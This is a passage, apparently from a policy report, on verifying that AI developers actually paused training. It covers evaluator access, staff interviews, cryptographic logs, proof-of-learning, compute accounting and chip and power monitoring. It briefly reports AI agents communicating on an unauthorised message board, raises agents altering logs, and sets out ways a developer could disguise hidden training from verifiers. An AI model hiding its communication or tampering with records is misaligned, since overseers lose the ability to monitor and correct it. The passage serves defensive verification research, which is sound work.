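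Both companies objected to this description. Anthropic said it did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text. Anthropic's October terms for METR are clearly better than those the sources had described a week earlier. But SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, is on the lowest of the company's three tiers of access and still needs permission to publish.

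Developers have real reasons to limit evaluators' access. Customer data belongs to other people. Anthropic says it usually withholds model architecture because evaluators may work for several developers, although it will consider sharing it when an assessment depends on it. It also regards details of training and computing power as commercial secrets, and a verifier of a pause needs those details. Evaluators are also vulnerable to theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

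According to Reuters, the companies discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Being watched would make it impossible for evaluators to talk privately with an engineer. The ban on working at two developers, if it applied to whole organisations, would have excluded METR from OpenAI in November, and few groups have comparable experience.

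METR says it can protect secrets without giving the developer control over its conclusions. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest limiting information to a closed group within METR. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and let evaluators disclose any redactions or limits on access. More than 200 researchers had signed a letter in September asking for similar conditions and for protection from retaliation.

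METR has also shown that an evaluator can see confidential information and report on it indirectly. According to METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), METR read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk of models sabotaging the company and judged the redactions by four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons for them. In an earlier review, Anthropic told METR how much it had scaled up effective computing power between models but withheld the figure from the public.

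An evaluator of a training pause could answer most of the trade-secret objection by publishing its findings while keeping the dates of future runs and the size of the clusters confidential. It could report that it found no job covered by the pause between the stated dates, and that the unexplained chip-hours were too few to matter. Readers would have to trust the evaluator, but they would no longer depend on the developer alone.

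Dependence on the developer's goodwill is harder to remove. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood disclosed that they edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their August report in response to OpenAI's comments, and that a wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced their judgement calls. They stood by their findings and said that any important redactions were marked. An evaluator who discovered one stray RL job during a pause would face the same temptation to describe it gently. The agreement can help by requiring the evaluator to publish every exception above a set number of chip-hours, so that the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether to be tactful.

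### When the evidence is something an employee said

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may not publish information based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a job on the list of paused runs never stopped. OpenAI could settle the matter by confirming this in a signed attestation. Apollo could also find the job in the records it is allowed to see, but its access covers material relevant to subversion by models and may not extend to the scheduler's log. If neither happens, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to give an attestation. OpenAI knows whether its own job ran, so a refusal would look bad, just as buyers in Grossman's model assume the worst when a seller won't disclose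 a product's quality. But readers could draw that inference only if they knew what OpenAI had refused to confirm, and it is unclear from Apollo's published terms whether Apollo could tell them.

The rule sensibly requires corroboration, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours. But it lets the company decide whether to corroborate evidence against itself. A better rule would let Apollo request the specific record that could confirm or refute what the employee said.

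OpenAI also approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo, and if anyone else approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in the same report that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

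The approved list of employees is a serious obstacle to verifying a pause. The people who keep the cluster running are the most likely to notice a job that should have stopped, but OpenAI has little reason to put them on a list for a study of model behaviour. An engineer who wanted to report the job would have to tell the company first. Slack messages would also help, because staff who stop and restart jobs usually tell one another at the time, before anyone has thought about how the messages will look.

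### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that he had been told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any company intellectual property. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question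 the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three also warned that their dismissals had frightened former colleagues.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and remained committed to outside evaluation.

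Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI or the researchers are right, because OpenAI has not published the details and the researchers say they never received them. Either way, staff may become less willing to share what they know about a pause. An engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs after working with outside evaluators will be more hesitant to mention an odd log entry. Whistleblower laws would offer limited protection, since they mostly cover reports to officials.

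A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 50 employees would have to know about a secret run, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of telling an outsider while the pause lasts. The chance that at least one talks is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent.

If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance of speaking up to 0.3 per cent, the chance that at least one of the 50 does so falls to 14 per cent. A verifier who began with a 10 per cent suspicion of a breach and heard nothing would lower it to about 6 per cent in the first case and 9 per cent in the second. Even the 6 per cent figure is probably too optimistic, because colleagues influence one another. If a manager has persuaded the whole team that its work is exempt from the pause, all 50 may stay quiet because they believe they are doing nothing wrong.

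The end of OpenAI's September pause gives some idea of how well staff keep routine secrets. Many employees must have known about the restart, yet the news seems not to have leaked in the 22 days before the company announced it. Staff had no obvious wrongdoing to report, because OpenAI had not promised to announce the restart.

OpenAI could reduce the damage by stating in writing what any employee may tell an evaluator without permission. For a pause, the list could be limited to whether a covered job ran, when, and on whose orders. An employee who kept to the list would know the conversation was safe, and the company would still control discussion of architecture and research methods.

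### Auditors, interviews and signatures

Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 verification mechanisms. Four rely on people and paperwork: resident auditors, interviews, attestations signed by several people, and records the developer produces on request.

A resident auditor works on the developer's premises for long periods, as the IAEA's inspectors did in North Korea. The auditor can ask about a job while it is running and turn up unannounced, whereas a developer that supplies records on request has time to prepare them. But a resident auditor sees many secrets, and may not recognise a disguised training job without deep technical knowledge. METR's team at Anthropic is the nearest existing example, although its mandate is much wider than verifying a single pause.

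Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as an informal exemption or a team that never received the order to stop. They are weakest when the company chooses who attends, or when staff have rehearsed their answers. An honest witness may also not know the answer. OpenAI acknowledged that one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, while the leaders who handled the security incident on 5 July were unaware that the board existed. If an interviewer had asked those leaders in early July whether agents were communicating without permission, they could have sincerely said no.

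If ten employees signed an attestation, each would have something to lose if it were exposed as false, but nine of the signatures would add little if all ten people had relied on the same briefing. It would be better for each person to sign for the jobs they control. For example, a manager might attest that no covered RL job ran on two named clusters between 4 and 18 August, and list any exceptions. The verifier could then compare the statements with a list of clusters to find any that nobody had signed for. OpenAI said in August that it was clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and those people would be the obvious signatories.

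Evaluators have used a version of this method on other questions. METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff to review a risk report by Anthropic, and asked the company for assurances about which models the report covered. METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice that its staff had misunderstood one another on one point. Similar questions could reveal a misunderstanding at a developer that sincerely believes it has stopped all covered training.

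Interviews work best once the verifier has the raw logs and can ask about particular jobs in them, but before the company signs a statement. After that, staff would know what account their answers are supposed to match.

### Four levels of assurance

Evaluators also need a way to tell readers how much assurance a clean result provides. One proposal for auditing frontier developers defines four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from AAL-1, a time-limited examination of a system, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. Under the proposal, a third party with secure access to non-public information rigorously checks a developer's safety and security claims. The proposal also argues that even the best current assessments of AI developers lack features that are standard in more established industries.

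Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI rank closest to the bottom of this scale. METR's work at Anthropic ranks higher on duration and access, but METR's staff still use systems that Anthropic runs, so it falls well short of AAL-4. PwC's years of assessing Facebook showed that a long engagement does not by itself protect an auditor from being misled.

The level of assurance a pause needs depends on who wants it. A regulator that mainly fears an honest mistake could learn a lot from a short audit, provided the auditor has the full job list and can question the engineers. A rival company or foreign government deciding whether to halt its own training would want something close to AAL-4. Interviews and signatures alone cannot provide that, because every witness works for the developer and every log comes from its machines. The auditor would need records it could check against evidence the developer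 cannot easily fake.

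## Training records that an outsider can recompute

A developer could enter something false in a log, or alter the log after an evaluator asks to see it. Cryptography can expose later alterations, but to catch an entry that was false from the start, a verifier has to repeat some of the computation it describes and compare the results.

### Fixing a record on the day

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. A developer can therefore send a third party the fingerprint of today's job log and keep the log itself. If the developer hands over the log six months later, the third party can recompute the fingerprint and check whether it matches. Cryptographers call this a commitment.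 The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log as long as the developer adds a secret random number before computing the fingerprint, so that nobody can guess short entries by trial and error.

The developer can use a Merkle tree to show an auditor one job out of 10,000 without revealing the rest. It hashes every log entry to get a fingerprint, hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until only one remains, then lodges that fingerprint. To prove later that an entry was in the log, it supplies the entry and about 14 intermediate fingerprints.

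*SciCheck* (2026) applies this to training. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the trainer posts a single fingerprint of all that epoch's checkpoints to a public ledger. A random number generated only afterward determines which stretches of training the verifier will check, so the trainer can't prepare only those. The trainer can then delete the checkpoints the verifier won't need, which saves a lot of storage because a single checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes. Frontier pretraining may pass through most of its data only once, so a developer using this scheme would have to post fingerprints more often than once per epoch.

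OpenAI and Anthropic could have filed a fingerprint of their job logs with METR on each day of the 2026 pauses, at almost no cost. If an employee or one of the companies' own AI agents had later altered a log, it would no longer have matched its fingerprint. Neither company could have claimed later that it kept no log. But a developer can commit to a false log as easily as to a true one. The commitment only forces the developer to decide on its account before it knows what a verifier will ask, and stops it from changing that account if a cloud supplier's invoice contradicts it.

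### Proof-of-learning

A verifier could test a training record by repeating the whole run, but that would take as much computation as the original. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed checking only some of the stretches of training between checkpoints. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues developed a full scheme of this kind in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove having trained it, and customers to be able to check that hired computers had done the training they paid for.

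The trainer saves checkpoints of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at regular intervals. It also records the training settings and which data it used at each step, with fingerprints of that data, then signs and timestamps the record. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps up to the next, and measures how far the resulting weights are from the recorded ones. It concentrates on the intervals where the weights changed most, because genuine updates tend to be small and a forger's errors are easier to spot in large ones.

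The recomputed weights rarely match the originals exactly, because rounding differences between machines build up. Jia and colleagues measured this error on two small image-recognition networks, as a fraction of the distance between two models trained separately from scratch. For the smaller network, repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the entire run from the same starting point gave about 0.96, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as a separately trained model would be. The verifier therefore has to check short stretches and accept a small difference in each. Saving one checkpoint per epoch, as developers commonly do, kept the error well below 1.

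The scheme assumes that a cheater doesn't know the random choices made in the original run and wants to use less computing power than honest training would. Even against such a cheater, it proved weaker than its designers had hoped, and other researchers later produced false proofs that passed the original check. A developer hiding a training run would be even harder to catch, because it knows everything about its own runs and might be willing to use twice the computing power to conceal one.

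### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter standard. The trainer must show which data produced a model, and the check must hold even if the trainer knows the true record and will spend any feasible amount to fake a different one.

Part of the answer is to stop the trainer from choosing the order of the data. The trainer computes a fingerprint of the whole dataset and uses it as a seed, the number from which a program generates all its "random" choices. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the dataset produces an entirely different order, so the trainer can't work backwards from a finished model to a false training history.

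Choi and colleagues also found that a model briefly fits the examples it has just trained on better than similar examples it has not. A verifier can test each checkpoint for this effect on a small sample of the data that the trainer says it used immediately before. If the effect is missing, the model probably did not train on that data. Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (adjustable weights) and on published checkpoints of other language models with up to a billion. When they sampled 1 per cent of the data, their new tests used about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training. The verifier still has to re-run suspicious stretches of training, which takes more computation.

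These tests caught every forgery method then published, but Choi and colleagues call them an opening proposal and do not claim to have proved them secure. A trainer could still add a modest amount of undeclared data to a few stretches of training undetected. This matters a great deal when looking for a hidden flaw in a model, but much less when checking whether training stopped.

The more serious limitation for the 2026 pauses is that the method does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own data during training and the trainer cannot fix the data and its order beforehand. The trainer could instead commit to each batch of attempts and scores before using them to adjust the model, and a verifier could then repeat the adjustment. But the verifier would also have to confirm that the model produced those attempts and that the stated grader gave those scores. An environment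 in which the model uses outside software may not behave the same way twice.

### Getting the same answer twice

Computers round most results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. An AI chip splits long sums across thousands of parallel units, and different chips split them differently. As *Hawkeye* (2026) points out, an auditor who repeats an honest computation on another machine may therefore get a different result.

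Jia and colleagues dealt with this by allowing a margin of error, but any margin leaves some room for undeclared changes. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues removed the need for a margin in *OPEN-1B* (2026). Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that does every sum in a fixed order, so that Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors all produce identical results. They used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens (fragments of text), using 48 Nvidia H100 chips for 29.5 days. They published the data, the code, a fingerprint for every step and a checkpoint every hundred steps. Anyone can replay a step on a single machine and check that the result matches exactly, and enough volunteers could check the whole run together.

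On all 48 chips, the software processed text 5.2 times more slowly than a well-tuned conventional version. A three-month frontier run slowed by that much would take more than 15 months, which no developer with competitors is likely to accept. Computing a fingerprint at every step cut the speed by a further 22 per cent, although Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate most of that reduction. The software is also proprietary, so a suspicious verifier would want to inspect it before relying on it.

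*ReplayAudit* (2026) is designed for customers who pay someone else to fine-tune a model, that is, to train a finished model further for a particular purpose. It got exact matches under easier conditions, in tests where the auditor's hardware and software matched the trainer's. An auditor could easily find matching machines in the developer's own data centre, but would then have to trust them. *Hawkeye* is an attempt to reproduce a graphics chip's numerical quirks on other hardware. If that works for large models, an auditor could use independent machines while the developer trained at full speed.

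### What a re-run can show about a halt

Both the exact and approximate methods can help establish that a particular run made no progress during a suspension. The developer submits a fingerprint of the last checkpoint on the day it halts the run. After the restart, the verifier repeats the first stretch of training from that checkpoint. If the result matches the developer's next checkpoint, the run resumed exactly where it had stopped, and the model carried over no progress from the pause. OpenAI could have offered this evidence for runs it resumed on 1 October, at least to an auditor able to replay RL training.

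Anthropic's postponed pretraining run has no last checkpoint to deposit, but a verifier could still check when it started by adapting the random-seed method that Choi and colleagues proposed. If the verifier supplied part of the seed on the agreed day in January, the starting weights would depend on a number nobody had known before, so the resulting model could not have begun training earlier.

In both cases the developer could have spent the pause training a different model. Jia and colleagues designed their proof to expose someone who claims to have done training that never took place, but a developer that breaks a suspension will hide the training and submit no proof of it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, recommends that companies publish fingerprints of their training records, but acknowledges that this would not prove that they "*hadn't also* trained undisclosed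 models".

### Working back from the chips

Shavit's own scheme therefore starts with the hardware. At random moments, software built into each chip would save a fingerprint of whatever part of a model was in the chip's memory. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the stored fingerprints and ask the developer for the training record behind each one. If the developer had no valid record, it would have to explain what the chip had been doing. The developer would show the records only inside a neutral cluster that both sides trusted and that was disconnected from the outside world, so the inspectors would never take away the developer's data or models.

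Catching smaller training runs requires more inspections. Shavit considers a developer with 100,000 H100s, each saving a fingerprint every ten days on average. If the limit were set at the computing power used to train PaLM, a Google model from 2022, inspectors would have to examine about 3,000 chips a year. They would then have a 90 per cent chance of catching, within 30 days of its end, a run that reached twice the limit. With a limit 50 times higher, about 60 chips a year would be enough.

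Those figures suit a permanent rule better than a short suspension. A chip that saves a fingerprint every ten days on average has a one-in-three chance of saving none during an eleven-day pause, so the verifier would need more frequent fingerprints or more inspections. Many chips already sold lack the security features the scheme requires. The scheme also depends on a method for recognising false training records, which Shavit left for others to find, and RL is again an unsolved case.

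To avoid relying on the chips, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier fingerprint and timestamp all data entering and leaving a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared workloads accounted for that traffic.

### Compute accounting at frontier scale

Until such equipment exists, a verifier can try compute accounting with the developer's own records. Suppose that a developer with 100,000 chips suspends all its training for eleven days, the longest that OpenAI's wider September pause can have lasted. The cluster can deliver

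100,000 × 24 × 11 = 26.4 million chip-hours.

The verifier confirms what happened in 95 per cent of them, which leaves 1.32 million unexplained. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Donaghy and colleagues' conventional comparison software achieved 40.5 per cent of that on a single server with eight chips, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption. The unexplained time could then have supplied

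1,320,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about six times the computation used to train GPT-3, and roughly a tenth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. The result depends on how efficiently the chips ran. On six servers joined by a slow network, the same software achieved only 26.6 per cent of their peak speed, which would reduce the total to about 1.3 × 10²⁴.

A verifier could judge a gap of this size against the proposed limits for international agreements collected in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). The table shows how much of the example cluster a developer would need to reach three of these limits in eleven days.

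| Proposed limit | Share of the cluster's chip-hours | Chips running throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations in total | 26% | 26,300 |
| 10²⁴ operations in total | 2.6% | 2,630 |
| 10²³ operations of post-training | 0.26% | 263 |

Post-training is the work done on a model after pretraining, including RL. To rule out a violation of the strictest post-training limit, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.7 per cent of the chip-hours. Even an honest developer might struggle to account for that many. Donaghy and colleagues spent 29.5 days on their run but trained for only 27.8 of them, and lost the rest, about 6 per cent, to failures and engineering problems. A developer can log such interruptions, but the verifier still has to confirm that the chips were idle.

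A developer can also hide spare chip time inside declared jobs by understating how efficiently they ran. Donaghy and colleagues trained the same model design on the same eight chips with two versions of their software, and the slower version needed nearly seven times as many chip-hours. Repeating part of a job therefore confirms what it computed, but not how long it occupied the chips. If a job ran at 40 per cent of peak speed and the developer declares 30 per cent, a quarter of the declared chip-hours were free for something else. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a given workload should run as an unsolved research problem. A verifier could get a rough estimate by repeating a sample of the job on identical hardware and timing it.

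The verifier also has to check the chip-hours that the developer declares as serving customers. Repeating a sample of that work requires the customers' requests, which the developer may have no right to hand over. A neutral cluster would help, but Scher and Thiergart think that building computing facilities both sides trust would itself be difficult.

### Counting every chip the developer can use

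The calculation assumed that the developer has 100,000 chips. If the developer has another 5,000 unknown to the verifier, it can account for every hour on the declared cluster and still carry out 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations elsewhere. The verifier therefore needs a list of every chip available to the developer, with its type, its location and the dates when it entered and left service.

Shavit proposes an international directory of chip owners. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips, so governments could count the chips as they left the factory and record each later sale. But by then manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands. Scher and Thiergart suggest starting with the chips in existing data centres, where inspectors could count them and install cameras to make sure none left. They would rather track chips than search for secret buildings,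 partly because developers can increasingly split one training run across several sites. They think even sites with about 5,000 chips may need monitoring.

A verifier could learn much of this about a single company from ordinary business records. A chip costs enough to appear in purchase orders, delivery notes, insurance policies and the company's accounts, and the seller has its own copy of the invoice.

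Rented chips are easier to overlook. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the missing 1.32 million chip-hours would cost $3.3 million, which could easily escape notice in the accounts of a company that spends billions on computing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing cloud suppliers' allocation logs, bills and usage records. For each customer, the supplier would calculate

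peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds in use × number of chips.

Suppliers would report the totals twice a year to the US export control agency or to approved auditors. They would probably also have to share information with one another, because a customer could split its work among several of them. The verifier would need daily figures to check a training pause, because eleven days of heavy use could go unnoticed in a six-month total.

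A cloud supplier may know its customer only by the name on the contract. The verifier therefore also needs the names of the developer's subsidiaries, research partners and contractors, and of any other company that lends the developer computing capacity. A manager could swear that this list is complete, and the verifier could then compare it with the suppliers' customer records.

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips over several months. Hidden RL training during an eleven-day pause could use far fewer chips for far less time. A verifier would therefore need a more complete list of chips, and less unexplained chip use, than a treaty on large training runs would require.

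## Chip activity, power use and model scores as signs of training

A verifier who re-runs a sample of the declared jobs learns little about the chips that the developer says were idle or serving customers. But a chip's power draw, memory use and data exchange vary with the work it does, and instruments can measure some of this variation without the developer's logs. Outsiders can also test the developer's models to check whether they improved more than they could have through the declared work alone.

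### How training and inference differ

A training run repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The chips work through a batch of data and calculate a gradient, which is a list of how much to adjust each of the model's weights. They combine their gradients over the network, update the weights and start the next batch. In a large run, thousands of chips repeat this cycle in step, often every few seconds.

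Chips draw more power while they calculate than while they wait for one another. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that when tens of thousands of chips waited or restarted together, the data centre's power draw could change instantly by tens of megawatts.

A model that serves customers writes one token at a time, and the chips read the weights from memory again for each token. Each chip's processing units therefore spend much of their time waiting for data, which tends to lower the power draw. Separate groups of chips answer separate customers, so their activity isn't synchronized, and the load rises and falls with demand.

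Training also takes more memory than serving. To serve a model with 100 billion weights, the chips typically store about 2 bytes per weight, or 200 gigabytes. Training it with common settings takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,600 gigabytes, because the software also keeps a gradient and several running values for each weight.

| Measurement | Pretraining | Serving customers | RL training |
|---|---|---|---|
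| Power | High, with dips on all chips at once | Uneven, follows demand | Steady on the chips that generate attempts, dips on those that learn |
| Memory | About 16 bytes per weight | About 2 bytes per weight, plus the conversations in progress | Both |
| Data sent between groups of chips | Gradients for the whole model, every cycle | Little more than text | Text to the learning chips, new weights back |
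| Weights | Change every cycle | Stay the same for days or weeks | Change every few minutes or hours |

Software can learn from readings like these to tell computing jobs apart. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang and colleagues published labelled readings of power draw and memory use from chips in a university cluster. They invited other researchers to identify the neural network design each job was training, and standard methods got most of them right. But those methods only distinguished between kinds of training job, and nobody had tried to disguise the jobs. Someone verifying a pause has to distinguish training from inference on a far larger cluster, whose owner may want the two to look alike.

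Scher and Thiergart think sorting jobs by power use and similar outward measures would probably be difficult if a government were determined to cheat. They are more hopeful if inspectors get temporary access to the code, because inspectors could then run the developer's real workloads and record those measures for each one.

A company could hide training by filling the regular dips in its power use with pointless calculations, or by running training and customer requests on the same chips. Honest companies also smooth out the dips, with batteries or filler work, because sudden swings of many megawatts can disturb the electricity grid. The absence of regular dips is therefore poor evidence that training has stopped.

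Even a small error rate can also produce many false alarms on a large cluster. If a developer has 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers, and the verifier's software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the servers doing inference, there will be about 125 false alarms at any moment. A hidden run on 107 chips, the size of the gap in the two-week example at the start, would fill 14 servers. Even if the software caught all 14, about nine out of ten alarms would be false.

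The verifier can improve on this by watching the same servers for several days, because a hidden run probably stays on the same servers while random errors occur on different ones. The software could still misclassify an unusual but legitimate job every time, so a server it flags repeatedly is a good candidate for a re-run or a question to an engineer.

### Reinforcement learning is mostly generation

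OpenAI's summer pause and Anthropic's both concerned RL training, which is the hardest kind to tell from customer service. The reason is easiest to see in the arithmetic. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per weight, and learning from it takes roughly six. But chips generate text inefficiently. If they reach 10 per cent of their peak speed while generating and 40 per cent while learning, the chip time for each token divides as

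2 / 0.10 = 20 for generating, and 6 / 0.40 = 15 for learning.

Generating then takes 57 per cent of the chip time. If the developer learns from only a quarter of the attempts and discards the rest, the share rises to 84 per cent, all of it the same kind of work that chips do for customers. These figures rest on assumed efficiencies, which vary a lot between models, but generating will often take more than half of the chip time.

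RL training still differs from serving customers in two ways. The model's attempts go to a grader inside the data centre, while a customer's answer leaves the building. RL training can also run at full load all night, when customer demand usually falls. A developer could remove both differences by training the model on its customers' conversations. The chips generating text would then really be serving customers, and only the smaller group of chips that update the model would show signs of training.

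RL training changes the weights, unlike inference, and this is the most dependable difference between them. A verifier could fingerprint the weights on each serving chip every day, as in Shavit's scheme, and ask the developer about any changes. The fingerprint would have to include any add-on weights, because developers can train a small set of these and leave the main model unchanged. The developer would also need to declare ordinary product updates.

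Even if the fingerprints stay constant, the developer could store attempts and scores during the pause and train on them after it ends. Old attempts are less useful because an earlier version of the model produced them, but they would still give the restarted run a head start. Neither company's announcement covered this case, and a verifier would need terms that specify whether collecting attempts counts as training.

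### Monitoring hardware

Fingerprinting weights on thousands of chips requires something in the data centre that the verifier trusts. Baker and colleagues sort the options into six layers, three based on hardware and three on people. They think each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own, so anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | What it could show about a pause | How ready it is | Who would have to act |
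|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which code and weights each chip ran | Simple versions are common, but versions fit for verification are not | Chip makers; owners may have to replace older chips |
| Devices that copy traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared jobs | Someone still has to build or identify suitable devices, and work out the analysis | Site operator, with devices that both sides have vetted |
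| Sensors such as power meters | Whether total activity fits the declared jobs | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and good predictions of power use are all unfinished | Site operator, plus a trusted cluster for re-running jobs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden or relabelled runs | Could start soon | Governments and developers |
| Staff interviews | Exemptions and contradictions | Could start soon | Verifier, usually with the developer's consent |
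| National intelligence | Undeclared sites and private orders | Already exists; outsiders can rarely check the findings | A government, possibly alone |

The chip features include secure boot, which stops a chip from starting software that lacks an approved signature, and Confidential Computing, which isolates a job and can produce a signed record of the code the job loaded. These features could leave the smallest margin of error of any layer, but they require the verifier to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, which a rival government may refuse to do.

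Technicians can attach some versions of traffic devices and power sensors to chips already in use, which is an advantage. But both need a neutral cluster, as Shavit's scheme does, and nobody has built one for this purpose. If someone compromised that cluster, two of the three hardware layers could fail together, so the design's six layers are less independent than they may appear.

Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. Their working paper is based on published research and 18 expert interviews, so the six layers are a design that nobody has tested as a whole.

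*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a secure processor that sits beside the chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or restrict which other chips the chip can exchange data with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

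Developers have reason to be wary of that device, because a fault could destroy a working chip and whoever controls the device could perhaps shut down a rival's business. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action through monitoring equipment. For a short pause, a device that only records would be enough and much easier to accept. It would have to be installed beforehand, since no developer will refit 100,000 chips for an eleven-day halt.

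### Slowing the connections between chips

Another approach makes large training runs impractical, so that the verifier has less to detect. Technicians would divide the cluster into small groups of chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128-chip groups whose outside connections are fast enough for text but not for gradients.

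The difference in size is enormous. For a model with 100 billion weights, a gradient at 2 bytes per weight comes to 200 gigabytes. If a group generates 100,000 tokens a second and each takes 4 bytes, its customers need only 0.4 megabytes a second. With a limit of 1 megabyte a second, the group could serve all of them, but sending one gradient would take

200,000 megabytes / 1 megabyte per second = 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days.

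The group could send four gradients during an eleven-day pause. Pretraining needs many thousands of exchanges.

Some newer methods let groups train separately and exchange results only once every 500 cycles. If a cycle takes ten seconds, the groups would exchange results every 83 minutes, and the connection would still be about 40 times too slow. Compressing the data would narrow the gap, so the limit would need regular review.

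The limit is less effective against RL training. The generating groups can send their attempts as text, which is small enough for the slow connection. If the learning group trains only an add-on a thousandth of the model's size, it can send the new weights back in 200 seconds. The learning would still have to fit on 128 chips. At the rate assumed for compute accounting, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, one group could perform about 4.9 × 10²² operations in eleven days. That is about half of the strictest post-training limit in the last section, and is plenty for research.

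Limiting the connections between groups of chips is probably the most practical hardware proposal for a pause in pretraining. Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. Inspectors would have to visit the site and make sure nobody reconnected the cables. The developer could keep earning money from its chips, although very large models may not fit in one group. Video services would also need more capacity than text services.

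A location check could also help to show that chips have not moved. Each chip sends signed replies to several servers around the world, and each server times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret signing key could fake its location. The check might reveal that chips had been moved to another continent, but it could not show what they were computing.

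### Evidence from outside the building

A power company can give a verifier a record of power use that the developer did not write. Suppose the 100,000-chip cluster draws about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, or 130 megawatts, and the developer halts a run on 30,000 chips. If those chips then sit idle and draw a third as much, consumption falls by 26 megawatts, or 20 per cent, which the power company's meter would easily register. But if the developer uses the chips to serve customers, and they draw 80 per cent as much as before, consumption falls by only 6 per cent. Lower customer demand over a weekend could cause a similar fall.

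A secret run on 107 chips would draw about 0.14 megawatts, roughly a thousandth of the total. Ordinary electricity meters also record averages over 15 minutes or more, which hides the rise and fall of power use within a training cycle. A verifier would need a faster recorder on the site's supply or, better, on separate parts of the cluster.

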